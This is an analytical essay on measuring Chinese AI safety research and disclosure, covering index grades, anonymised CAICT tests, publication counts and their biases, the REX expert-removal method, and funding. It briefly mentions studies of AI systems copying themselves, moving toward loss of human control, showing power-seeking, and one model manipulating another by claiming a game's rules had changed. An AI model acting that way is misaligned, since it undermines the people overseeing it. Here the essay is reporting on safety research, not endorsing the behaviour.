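The Future of Life Institute's grades for Chinese developers also depend heavily on what the companies make public. In the 2025 edition of its index, the institute converted its letter grades to the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0. If it kept that scale in summer 2026, the D- given to Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai is worth 0.7, DeepSeek's F is worth 0, and the highest-graded company's C+ is worth 2.3.

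The index covers much more than test results. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute attributed Anthropic's first place to its openness about risk assessment, its safety framework, its spending on safety research, its legal form as a public benefit corporation and its support for state laws such as California's SB 53. A Chinese developer could match the first three, but the last two are tied to American law and politics and have no obvious equivalent in China. A low grade therefore partly reflects how a company fits into a system of voluntary commitments that matters less in China, where the government expects to set the rules itself. Labenz's best guess is that this is why the Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks never did so. He still considers it a real failure because they had made the promise.

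Missing information tends to count against a company because reviewers can't credit tests they don't know about. DeepSeek's F could fit a company that hardly tests its models or one that tests them thoroughly in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does for frontier risks. There is a good argument for grading this way, since the public can't rely on results it can't see, and companies would have little reason to be open if reviewers gave secretive ones the benefit of the doubt. But the grades then measure how far a company lets outsiders check its work, so two companies could get the same grade even if one's models were much safer.

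DeepSeek got its F in July, four months before Concordia published the commissioned assessment. That assessment might well improve DeepSeek's next grade, because the Future of Life Institute listed "strong external testing" among OpenAI's merits in the summer edition.

### CAICT's tests without names

CAICT, the state-affiliated think tank, has tested many Chinese models and published results that outsiders mostly can't match to a model. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It sorted them into four levels of risk:

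| Risk level | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

ChinAI takes these figures from a November 2025 CAICT report and notes that most of the report's results are anonymised. The two high-risk models have their own test results, but without the names these would be little help to a company choosing between Qwen and GLM. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that most of the coding models CAICT evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. This is a serious finding about the industry, but it gives individual developers little reason to feel embarrassed.

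Only four of the 15 models were in the two safest categories, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. The totals give no such minimum for Z.ai or DeepSeek individually, because all four GLM models, or both DeepSeek models, could have been among the safest four.

Some of CAICT's other results are even harder to use. The November report describes an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. Taken literally, the rate tripled, but without the starting figure it could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The report does name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. An analyst could credit this result to a model, although it concerns content security rather than severe risks.

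The tests are also easy to miss altogether. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded from CAICT's regular updates that its safety benchmark had shrunk and now focused on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). An earlier issue of ChinAI, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, noted that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only hallucination results, whereas the benchmark had once included topics such as "appeal for power". Ding had overlooked the detailed tests of coding models, and he later corrected his conclusion. An American research firm checking 857 releases could also overlook them, since a specialist who reads Chinese did.

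Naming all 15 models would hardly change SemiAnalysis's totals. The number of releases with a matched result would rise from 31 to at most 46, or 5.4%, if CAICT's results counted as disclosure and none of the 15 models was already among the 31. The names would be more useful to people who use those models, two of which CAICT considered high risk.

CAICT planned to be more open in 2026. It invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests were to include coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms that companies use to develop large models. But a certificate may show only that a product passed, without a score to compare with other models' scores. Registration is also voluntary, so companies can leave out models they expect to do badly. If they do, the published results would make Chinese models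 look safer than the unnamed models did in 2025.

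## Work that publication counts leave out

Much of the work missing from publication counts is public, such as Chinese journal articles and government standards. The analysts behind the main counts mostly search English-language databases of papers. The counts also leave out test results that companies keep private.

### Articles in Chinese

Georgetown's CSET once included China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language academic publications, in its corpus of scholarly literature, alongside mostly English sources such as Web of Science. CSET's data brief *Counting AI Research* compared trends in AI publications with and without CNKI, since leaving the database out could change the results.

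The current figures don't include CNKI. According to ETO, Chinese policies have made it difficult to obtain Chinese-language publication data, so the Research Almanac now covers only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO warns readers to interpret its figures on China "especially carefully". The same limit applies when other publishers reuse the data. For example, Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) republishes CSET's counts for 2016 to 2024 with a note about the English-only coverage.

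A Chinese article can meet the language rule, as many do because their journals print an English abstract, and still be missing from the corpus. It must also be in one of the databases that ETO draws on, and ETO says that many Chinese publications appear only in China-based journals that none of them cover. Earlier versions of the corpus covered these journals better, before ETO and many other organisations outside China lost access.

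Foreigners still have some access to CNKI. *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*, a notice to subscribing libraries, lists material that became available again after a restriction. In one of the packages it describes, subscribers could see only abstracts and indexing for dissertations in seven subject series. Those records would be enough for a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts, so ETO's difficulty is presumably getting records in bulk.

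Counts based on mainly English-language databases could miss a large amount of Chinese-language work. In August 2019, three RAND Corporation researchers searched for "machine learning" in Scopus, one such database, and found 4,365 articles with a Chinese affiliation. A search for the Chinese equivalent on CNKI, a Chinese database, returned 10,733 results. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020) takes this to suggest that the two literatures were roughly equal in size, although the second figure is about two and a half times the first. The figures should be compared with some caution because CNKI also holds material such as dissertations.

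ETO's safety count for 2019 to 2024 has 5,057 fewer articles for China than for the United States. Chinese institutions would match the US total if, for every four of their articles in ETO's count, they had published three more that the count misses. The RAND searches found about ten Chinese-language results for every four English-language articles. If safety research were split between the languages in roughly that proportion, ETO's language limit alone would be enough to rank the two countries in the wrong order.

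Safety research probably isn't divided between Chinese- and English-language publications the way machine learning research is. A search for "machine learning" also turns up papers on predicting crop yields or diagnosing illnesses, whose readers may well prefer Chinese. Researchers who study jailbreaks, by contrast, compete for places at English-language conferences. Toner and Acharya searched with Chinese terms while the CSET corpus still included CNKI and found no extra clusters of safety papers.

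More recent evidence on frontier safety is similar. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, lists 12 recent technical safety papers by Chinese groups, all with English titles. Concordia's staff read Chinese, and most of the other items in the issue come from Chinese-language documents, so they could have included Chinese-language papers if they had thought any important enough. But the newsletter is for English readers, and its editors call the list a small subset of a "flood" of publications, so the list doesn't show what share of papers is in each language.

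Some work on severe risks exists only in Chinese, such as the 2021 paper by Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun on AI escaping human control. So does the 2024 speech in which Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced the "45-degree line", the idea that a model's safety should rise as fast as its capability; the producers of The Cognitive Revolution found no official English version. They also found no English coverage of the AI safety hub that Tsinghua University's College of AI opened in July 2026, even though one of the hub's five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Beijing to help lead it.

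A speech and a launch wouldn't be included in a count of papers, whatever languages it covered. The paper by Gao and Huang could be, but it's mainly an argument about future risks. This suggests that the language limit excludes more of the Chinese debate about severe risks than of the experiments. The limit probably lowers ETO's broad total for China substantially and Concordia's frontier total only slightly. Someone with library access to CNKI could test this in a few days by repeating the RAND search with Chinese terms for jailbreaks and value alignment and reading a sample of the results.

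### White papers, standards and draft laws

Chinese institutions also publish a lot of safety work in forms other than papers. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduces a fortnightly briefing from an American nonprofit that covers government filings, standards and laboratory releases as well as research. It says that so much material now comes out on research, policy and standards that hardly anyone could keep up with all of it alone. It also warns that people discussing international coordination often have an incomplete or outdated picture of China.

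According to ChinAI, CAICT's 2025 report on the governance of AI safety and security had four authors, who came from China's industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, the country's AI industry alliance and CAICT itself. They discuss a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks and a well-known international list of security flaws in language models. They include "value alignment lapses" among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. They also warn that open-source communities make misuse easier, and cite a hacking chatbot called KawaiiGPT that people could install in under five minutes.

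Most of the report summarises other people's work, and not always carefully. It describes a game in which DeepSeek beat ChatGPT by persuading it that the rules had changed, but Jeff Ding thinks the game was mislabelled as Chinese chess. The report also contains some original measurements, including CAICT's hallucination test, in which all 15 models had a hallucination rate of over 10%. An analyst could reasonably count the test as research and leave out the other slides, but that is hard to do in a database that stores whole documents.

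The standards committee TC260 has published something closer to research, a 90-page study of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with software tools. The study groups agents' risks by four abilities (perception, planning, memory and action), identifies 11 threats and suggests measures against each. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, it mostly concerns near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

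The study also proposes eight new standards, and TC260 prioritizes six of them for the next one or two years. They cover topics such as testing agents and securing groups of agents that work together. If companies follow these standards, the study could affect more products than most papers do, but ETO and Concordia would leave it out of their counts because they count papers.

ETO's definition of safety research would also leave out most legal work. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University published a 13-page draft of a basic AI law, the third such proposal from a group of Chinese legal experts. The draft would ban some uses of AI, including large-scale unlawful surveillance. It would also classify an activity as high-risk if its capacity to make automated decisions or spread across borders could trigger systemic risk.

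Adding these documents would raise China's total, but how much depends on whether one counts documents, threats or pages. TC260's study, for example, is one document that lists 11 threats in 90 pages. Many of these documents also mix safety with security, and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. A fair comparison would also have to add American standards, company reports and blog posts. Some Western safety research appears on company websites, so leaving out such work lowers both countries' totals, and nobody seems to have measured which total it lowers more.

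### The talk about removable experts

Unpublished research is harder to assess. According to the Almanac's documentation, military and commercial researchers may never write up their work, and ETO cannot tell how much of this work exists. A talk in Shanghai in July 2026 seemed to offer a rare glimpse of it.

Labenz, the podcast host, heard a talk at an event held around the World AI Conference whose title began "Toward Decoupling Capability Growth from Risk Growth". It was about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. According to the slides, a developer could switch off or remove the experts that held hazardous knowledge. Labenz thought the paper had not been published yet. His producers searched for it in English and Chinese and found nothing.

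In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory released a paper on the same idea, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They present REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete. They write that with REX, "capability growth and risk growth are decoupled", which is almost the title of the talk. Labenz didn't name the speakers, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the talk and the paper describe the same project, but the wording and the method make it likely.

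REX starts with a finished model. The researchers find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text, for example on biosecurity, than for ordinary text. They copy eight of these in each layer and weaken the originals. Then they train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies, while training on ordinary text runs without the copies and changes only the original experts. The hazardous knowledge in the originals fades because training no longer reinforces it. Extra training terms make the router send hazardous text to the copies. Before release, the developer deletes the copies and uses an existing unlearning method to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains. Authorised users can still have the full model.

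Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% before treatment on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 80.8% with the copies in place and 32.4% without them. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 82.4% to 77.2% over the whole process, mostly because it did worse on subjects close to biology and health.

The removal also lasted better than with other methods, but the main test was quite favourable to REX. The researchers trained the full model further and then deleted the copies. The hazardous score rose to only 42.8%, while the strongest rival method's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But someone who downloads the public model would train it after the deletion. When Jin and colleagues tried that order, the score rose to 63.0%, even though they had taken the life-science material out of the training data. That is still lower than the rival method's score, but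 much of the hazardous ability came back.

The paper is in English and gives Shanghai AI Laboratory as its authors' affiliation, so analysts who collect preprints can now find it. The research that seemed hidden in July was probably awaiting publication. In a fast-growing field, such delays make published counts understate current work. If every paper came out three months after its authors were ready to present it, and output kept growing as fast as Concordia's monthly count did between June 2025 and April 2026, the published count would be about 13% below the current level of work. American papers are also delayed, so the effect on a comparison between the countries would be much smaller.

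Even if no paper had followed, the talk would have been weak evidence of a body of unpublished research. Labenz noticed it because it resembled GRAM, a method from the American company AE Studio and Anthropic that he had discussed on several episodes. He didn't record how many other talks he heard or how many of those had papers, so a single unpublished talk could have been one of two or one of fifty. Researchers also give talks about projects that later fail, and some of that work deserves to stay unpublished.

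A better study would take the programmes of several Chinese safety workshops and check a year later which talks had led to papers. Comparing that publication rate with the rate for American workshops would show whether Chinese researchers hold back more of their work. The study would still miss work that nobody presents, such as a company's private tests. Military institutions do publish some of their work. One of the 12 papers in Concordia's newsletter is from the National University of Defense Technology and is about defending models against jailbreaks.

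### Credit for joint papers

Analysts also have to decide how to credit papers with authors in several countries. ETO gives each country full credit. With fractional credit, a paper with one author in China and one in the United States counts as half a paper for each country. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional credit to avoid counting joint papers twice, and puts China's share of the world's AI publications at nearly 36% in 2025.

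Joint papers are common enough for this choice to matter. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* found that in 2021, 28% of highly cited AI papers with an American affiliation were collaborations with China. The same papers made up about 17% of those with a Chinese affiliation, a smaller share because China had about 1.6 times as many highly cited AI papers.

Counting each joint paper in full for both countries narrows the percentage gap between them, because it adds the same amount to both totals. Suppose, for illustration, that 17% of the Chinese safety articles in ETO's count also had an American author. Splitting the credit for those roughly 1,150 articles evenly would take about 575 from each country's total. The Chinese total would then be 45% below the American one instead of 43%, so the effect on the comparison would be small.

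Across all scientific fields from 2010 to 2022, 33% of China's international papers were highly cited, compared with 10% of the papers its researchers wrote without foreign partners. If safety research follows the same pattern, joint papers make up a larger share of China's top-cited safety articles than of its safety articles overall. Foreign co-authors would then deserve some of the credit for the attention those articles received. Joint papers also raise the American figure, but by a smaller proportion, because the United States has more top-cited articles.

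CSET also compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which uses fractional credit. For 2018 to 2022, CSET found that American institutions produced more highly cited research on machine learning than Chinese ones, whereas the Australian institute found the opposite. The two organisations also used different databases, ways of selecting papers and definitions of "highly cited", so the comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from how they assign credit.

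Companies are even harder to credit correctly. Concordia's newsletter lists the institutions behind 11 of its 12 papers. Three of the 11 involve a company (China Mobile, Tencent or ByteDance), but each lists a university or Shanghai AI Laboratory first. Crediting only the first institution would therefore leave companies with no papers, while crediting every institution would give them three. Eleven hand-picked papers are too few to estimate how much Chinese companies contribute, but they show that counting only first institutions can miss company contributions.

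Giving every listed institution full credit for a paper can exaggerate a company's role. Suppose a doctoral student at Tsinghua spends a summer at Tencent and writes a safety paper mostly with colleagues from the university. If the student lists both institutions, Tencent gets credit for a full paper. Listing only Tsinghua would give Tencent no credit, even if the student did all the work on Tencent's computers. An analyst can't tell from the affiliations who had the idea, paid for the experiments or used the results.

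The new hub at Tsinghua will create more such cases. It plans to host foreign researchers in Beijing for limited periods and to pay for its students to work at similar hubs abroad. A paper by a visitor who lists Tsinghua will count toward China's total, and one by a Tsinghua student who lists only a London hub will count toward Britain's.

Smaller and newer organisations may lose credit because databases don't recognise them. In the corpus behind ETO's count, 28% of distinct organisations have no country listed. If most of these organisations are obscure, the share of papers affected must be smaller, but a start-up or new institute is more likely to be among them than an established university such as Tsinghua. This would lower the count for young AI companies in every country.

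### Work on smaller models

Concordia's rule on model size would lower an American count too, but it would put China at a disadvantage if Chinese researchers relied more on small models. That is plausible because so many of them work at universities, where groups usually have less computing power than AI companies.

The rule can also be hard to apply. One paper in Concordia's newsletter presents AgentDoG, a monitoring system from Shanghai AI Laboratory that flags unsafe behaviour by AI agents and explains where the risk came from. The laboratory released it in versions with four, seven and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. Its developers say that it diagnoses agents' failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A strict rule on model size would exclude AgentDoG, but it would qualify if the rule considered the systems that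 a monitor can protect. The missing papers could therefore include some with direct uses for frontier models, and an analyst would have to read papers on small models to find out how many.

### Estimating what two lists miss

An analyst with two lists of papers can estimate how many papers are on neither by using capture–recapture, a method from ecology. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

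With papers, the first list has n₁ entries, the second has n₂, and m papers are on both. The share of the second list that also appears on the first is m/n₂. If the lists are independent, this should be close to the first list's share of all the papers, n₁/N. Setting the two equal and solving for the total gives:

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose that one analyst finds 300 Chinese safety papers, another finds 400, and 150 papers are on both lists. These numbers are hypothetical. The estimated total is 300 × 400 / 150 = 800. Together, the analysts have found 300 + 400 − 150 = 550 different papers, so about 250 are on neither list. Chance alone would put a margin of roughly 70 papers on either side of the estimate of 800. Mistaken assumptions can do much more damage, as these invented cases show:

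| Case | Papers on both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two lists are independent | 150 | 800 | 800 |
| Both analysts find papers from famous laboratories more easily | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Both search only in English, and 400 more papers exist only in Chinese | 150 | 800 | 1,200 |
| The second list includes 100 papers outside the first list's definition | 150 | 800 | 600 |

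When both analysts know the same laboratories or use the same databases, a paper that one finds is more likely to be on the other's list, so the overlap grows and the estimate falls. If the search is only in English, the formula can give a good estimate of the English-language papers, but that estimate leaves out papers in other languages. In the third case in the table, 650 papers are on neither list, but the analyst would estimate that only 250 are.

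Different definitions push the estimate up, because a paper that only one analyst regards as safety research can't be on both lists. Murdick, Dunham and Melot, in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, showed that even a simple comparison of countries' AI research depends strongly on the datasets analysts use and how they identify the papers. An analyst who compared ETO's broad list with Concordia's narrow one without first applying the same definition to both would probably get a much too high total. Missed matches also push the estimate up, for instance when researchers change a paper's title between the preprint and the conference.

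Concordia's database, which held over 700 papers by November 2025, would be a good first list. ETO can't release its data because of licensing restrictions, but the conference survey on LessWrong could supply the second list. An analyst could select the Chinese papers in that survey that meet Concordia's definition, restrict both lists to the same months and count the matches. The estimated total would probably be too low, since Concordia is most likely to hear about papers accepted at leading conferences. A list compiled from CNKI would be a better check on the language gap, because someone searching there would find papers by a different route.

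None of this would help count work that is never published. The formula depends on every paper having some chance of appearing on each list, and a test that DeepSeek runs but never publishes has no chance of appearing on either.

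## How the counts compare and what has been inferred from them

ETO counted 6,772 Chinese safety articles for 2019 to 2024, an average of about 94 a month. Concordia AI counted six a month in mid-2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following winter. These figures aren't directly comparable, because ETO's average covers six years of fast growth and Concordia's data only start in April 2023.

ETO's growth rate allows a fairer comparison. If Chinese output rose by 365% from 2019 to 2024 at a steady rate, ETO's count was about 38 articles a month in 2019, 130 in 2023 and 177 in 2024. Concordia's count averaged about seven a month in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so ETO's was about 19 times as large in 2023 and ten times as large in 2024.

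### Why ETO's total is so much larger

From April 2023 to mid-December 2024, ETO's count would come to about 3,200 Chinese articles and Concordia's database to about 270. Even if ETO counted every paper in Concordia's database, those papers would make up only about 8% of ETO's count.

The authorship rules can explain only a small part of the gap between ETO's and Concordia's counts. ETO counts an article if at least one author is at a Chinese organisation, while Concordia requires a substantial Chinese contribution. If a third of ETO's Chinese articles had foreign co-authors and all of those were excluded, ETO's monthly figure for 2024 would fall from 177 to 118, still more than six times Concordia's. Excluding them all would be much stricter than Concordia's actual practice.

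Classification errors probably matter even less. If the precision and recall that ETO measured in validation also held for Chinese articles, about 48 of the 177 would be false hits, but the classifier would have missed about 33 others. Correcting for both would give 162 a month.

The effect of the sources is harder to estimate. ETO's databases cover many engineering journals that Concordia's staff are unlikely to search by hand. But Concordia can include a preprint even if ETO's data lists no institution for its authors, because Concordia's staff can check the paper itself.

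Most of the gap must therefore come from topic and model size, and model size is probably the more important of the two. Concordia accepts a wide range of topics, including watermarks and deepfakes, as long as the paper involves a frontier model. The ratio between the counts fell by almost half from 2023 to 2024, which also points to model size. Researchers may have kept studying robustness or interpretability but switched from small models to large language models. A more thorough search by Concordia would have had the same effect, though.

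ETO could settle most of this by taking a random sample of 300 of its Chinese articles from 2024 and having readers mark which of Concordia's rules each one fails. If the two counts differ only in scope, about 30 articles should pass every rule. ETO could also search its own data for the papers on Concordia's published list to see how many frontier papers its classifier misses.

### Fast growth and a small share

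Growth rates can make a small field look more important than it is. The table uses ETO's totals and growth rates to estimate annual output, again assuming steady growth:

| Country | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles in 2019 | Articles in 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 1,510 | 2,500 | 990 |
| China | 365% | 460 | 2,130 | 1,670 |
| India | 1,481% | 65 | 1,020 | 960 |

India's growth rate was four times China's, but India added far fewer articles. China added the most articles, so its growth can't be dismissed for the same reason. If China and the United States had kept growing at these rates, China would have taken the lead in 2025, with about 2,900 articles to 2,770. That lead is small enough that missing affiliations could reverse it.

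Concordia's count rose eightfold between 2023 and April 2026, but from a much lower base, so the increase was only 50 papers a month. ETO's broader count for China rose by nearly as much between 2023 and 2024 alone.

In the data from ETO's first release, safety's share of AI research was more than four times as high in the United States as in China. Because China publishes more AI research overall, it can be catching up in the number of safety papers while its AI researchers still devote a much smaller share of their work to safety.

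The share is the better measure of what Chinese institutions prioritise, but the absolute number is more useful for judging how much safety research China contributes.

### The missing American count

Nobody has published an American count using Concordia's rules. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, for an estimate and got a range of 50 to a few hundred safety papers a month for the United States or the wider English-speaking world. Since Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 a month for China, Labenz concluded that American output was higher by some multiple but not by an order of magnitude.

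The estimate is too vague to show that the United States is ahead. At 50 papers a month the two countries would be level, and at 300 the United States would produce more than five times as many as China. It's also unclear what the models counted, which may have included studies of small models that Concordia excludes. The comparison depends on which countries are included, since adding Britain, Canada and Australia to ETO's American total would raise it by up to 43%.

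ETO applies the same rules to both countries. It counts 1.75 times as many articles from the United States as from China over six years, and if each country's output grew at a steady rate, the ratio for 2024 would be about 1.2. These figures support Labenz's conclusion much better than the estimate he used, at least for safety research in the broad sense.

ETO's count also casts doubt on the top of his range. It would have included about 210 American articles a month in 2024, and about 255 a month by 2026 at the same growth rate. A count restricted to frontier models should be much smaller, so "a few hundred" would be plausible only if the definition were looser or ETO missed many American papers.

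The ratio of American to Chinese papers could still be very different for frontier safety than for safety as a whole. Concordia's 2024 count of Chinese frontier safety papers was about a tenth of ETO's count of all Chinese safety papers. If the American proportion were the same, the United States would have produced 21 frontier papers a month to China's 18. If it were 30%, the United States would have produced 63, or three and a half times as many as China. A higher American proportion is plausible because the United States has more of the leading developers and a large group of nonprofits that work mainly on frontier risks.

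A matched count would have to collect papers from the same months and sources, regardless of country. Readers would then apply one definition of frontier safety with the authors' names and institutions hidden, so that a laboratory's fame didn't influence them. The analysts would also need to decide beforehand how to credit joint papers and whether to include research that companies and nonprofits publish only on their websites. Excluding that research would probably lower the US count more than China's, because so much US safety research comes from such organisations.

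This wouldn't take much reading. If analysts found 400 frontier safety papers, with 100 from China and 200 from the United States, the ratio of American to Chinese papers would be 2, with a margin for chance of roughly 1.6 to 2.5. That is precise enough to distinguish parity from a threefold American lead. The conference survey on LessWrong would be a convenient starting point, since its compilers already have the papers' full text.

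### Whether serious work is overlooked

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* (October 2025), Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, and Labenz argued that Americans underestimate Chinese safety work. Tse said that Concordia had documented around 31 Chinese groups, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong, that had each published a few safety papers. Labenz said that in discussions of American AI policy, including some with technical staff at leading developers, people often assume that China will never slow down or doesn't care about safety.

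Labenz made a fuller case on The Cognitive Revolution after visiting China in July 2026. The Chinese papers he compared to Western research include one from as early as December 2024 on AI systems that copy themselves. At the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub, researchers showed the logos of Western groups such as Apollo Research and METR on their slides to credit them for prior work and inspiration. Labenz also learned of a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent follow the American safety debate and report on it every day. He doubts that many Americans follow the Chinese debate in a similar way.

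Their argument doesn't depend on an exact count. A few dozen serious papers would be enough to refute an American official who says that nobody in China cares about AI safety, whether China publishes half or a fifth as many as the United States.

There is also good evidence of growth, although the number of groups adds little to it. Tse's 2025 count of 31 groups is higher than the 28 in Concordia's 2026 edition, probably because the threshold for inclusion changed.

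It's less clear that the work is overlooked. Chinese safety articles are about as likely as American ones to be among ETO's most cited, though that ranking includes citations from within China. American developers know about at least some of the work. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations had moved closer to American and British ones. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Concordia's October visit to OpenAI was about international cooperation on AI risks. The neglect Labenz describes seems to be mostly among journalists and politicians. His main example is that no English-language outlet covered the Tsinghua launch.

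A better test would compare how often American frontier safety papers cite Chinese ones with how often Chinese papers cite American ones, matching the papers by topic and age. This would show whether researchers overlook Chinese work, which matters more for the science than press coverage does.

The similarity that impressed Labenz also makes it less worrying if American researchers don't read Chinese papers. They miss fewer new ideas if nearly every Chinese paper has a close American counterpart. The similarity matters more for diplomacy, because people who study the same failures in the same way should find it easier to agree on tests or limits.

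### What companies publish and promise

Elmgren, Singer and Guest are more sceptical. They wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They considered Chinese evaluation of frontier risks "far more nascent" than American and British work, and frontier safety a lower priority for China than AI development and economic growth. But they also saw progress, writing in their study for the Carnegie Endowment that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely.

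SemiAnalysis's audit supports their view of companies, as it found published results for only 31 of 857 releases. The best argument for giving the audit more weight than the paper counts is that companies decide which models to release and with what safeguards. A Tsinghua professor who publishes a study of deception can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek test their models for it.

Recent disclosures have weakened the argument somewhat. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for its Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

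These changes would barely affect the audit's overall percentage, because it includes releases since 2021. If the nine companies published results for all of their next 50 releases, the percentage would rise only from 3.6% to 8.9%. A separate figure for each year's flagship models would show a change much sooner.

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, also makes the old record sound a little better than it was. She writes that 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by a published safety report", but China Economic Review reported that only 1.1% had any results by launch, and a single test score was enough to count.

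Tencent's system card doesn't fulfil the Seoul commitments either, because it describes one model, not how the company will manage severe risks in general. A company could publish a thorough card without saying what result would make it delay a release.

Weak commitments also occur outside China. Elmgren and colleagues called compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" worldwide, and the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index described inadequate safety as "a global problem, not a regional one". Reviewers for the institute's 2025 index had praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires, and the report mentions binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting. The lack of published results is good evidence that outsiders can't check most Chinese models. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese developers are unusually indifferent to safety, and it provides almost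 no evidence about universities.

### Money and jobs for independent researchers

In an essay of 5 October 2026 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, which EconoTimes summarises, Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers in China have few full-time jobs open to them and "basically no money". Charitable funding and the rules for nonprofits favour established institutions, and commercial safety providers depend on finding paying customers.

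The rules also make foreign support difficult. A foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. An American donor therefore can't directly pay three researchers in Shanghai to work on an unusual idea for a few years.

This could strongly affect what kind of research gets done. Labenz says on The Cognitive Revolution that nearly all of the Western safety field came from small nonprofits that persuaded a wealthy patron to support an unpopular idea. Chinese researchers mostly have university careers, which reward work that colleagues already recognise. One professor who had published extensively on safety told him that researchers there didn't talk over lunch about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and that *AI 2027*, an American scenario about the future of AI,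 was "too political". This is only one conversation, but it fits Corvino's argument.

The counts also fit this explanation, since 20 of Concordia's 28 key groups are at universities. But they would look the same if universities were just good places to do the work. Monthly output rose despite the shortage of independent jobs that Corvino describes, so the shortage hasn't stopped the field from growing. It may have prevented some unusual research, but counting papers wouldn't reveal that.

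Figures on Chinese philanthropy don't show how much money goes to AI safety, because they have no category for it. EconoTimes cites an estimate that scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in donations in 2023, about a tenth of the total given to social organisations and Red Cross bodies. If a thousandth of the research donations had gone to AI safety, that would have been 14.6 million yuan, or about two million dollars, enough to support a few small groups, though the real amount could be far lower.

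There are some signs of new money and jobs, mostly inside established institutions. Labenz was told that the Tsinghua hub's funding came from neither the government nor the university, and guessed that it was philanthropic. Wagner and Lindblad mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance in a newsletter headline in October 2026. Neither development helps someone who wants to work independently of a university or a large company.

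Corvino's claim about careers would be fairly easy to test. An analyst could look up the first authors on Concordia's papers from 2023, most of whom were probably students or junior researchers, and check where they work now and whether they still publish on safety. If most had moved to ordinary AI jobs, the field would be losing experienced people even as the number of papers rose.

### Citations, awards and severe risks

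Tse's optimism and the Carnegie authors' doubts both concern severe risks, but the usual measures of quality weren't designed to identify research on those risks. ETO ranks articles on fairness in lending and articles on loss of control in the same list. An article in a large, established subfield has more potential readers to cite it, regardless of its relevance to severe risks.

The articles' age adds to the problem. If output grew at a steady rate, about 45% of ETO's Chinese articles came out before 2023. If the same is true of China's 916 top-cited articles, more than 400 of them came out when almost no models met Concordia's standard for the frontier. Some of that work will have proved useful for later models, but its citations don't show which.

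Concordia's awards and researcher rankings are even less direct evidence of relevance, because they cover whole careers. The descriptions of individual papers in *The State of AI Safety in China* are better evidence. More recently, Thorbecke reported that a Shanghai lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already appearing. A reader can tell from this description that the work concerns a severe risk, without knowing its citation count.

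To measure relevance, two readers could take a random sample of papers from Concordia's list, with names removed, and rate how directly each one addresses risks such as bioweapons or loss of control. Comparing these ratings with citation counts would show whether more-cited papers tend to be more relevant.

### Whether more papers mean safer models

Models' results on Concordia's monitoring platform haven't improved in step with the number of papers. The headline finding of a May 2026 report in the archive of Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter was that safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety" stagnated. An August update announced that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia had just released the platform's version 2.0, so some of that rise may come from a change in method. More capable models could also raise the risk even if their safeguards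 stayed the same.

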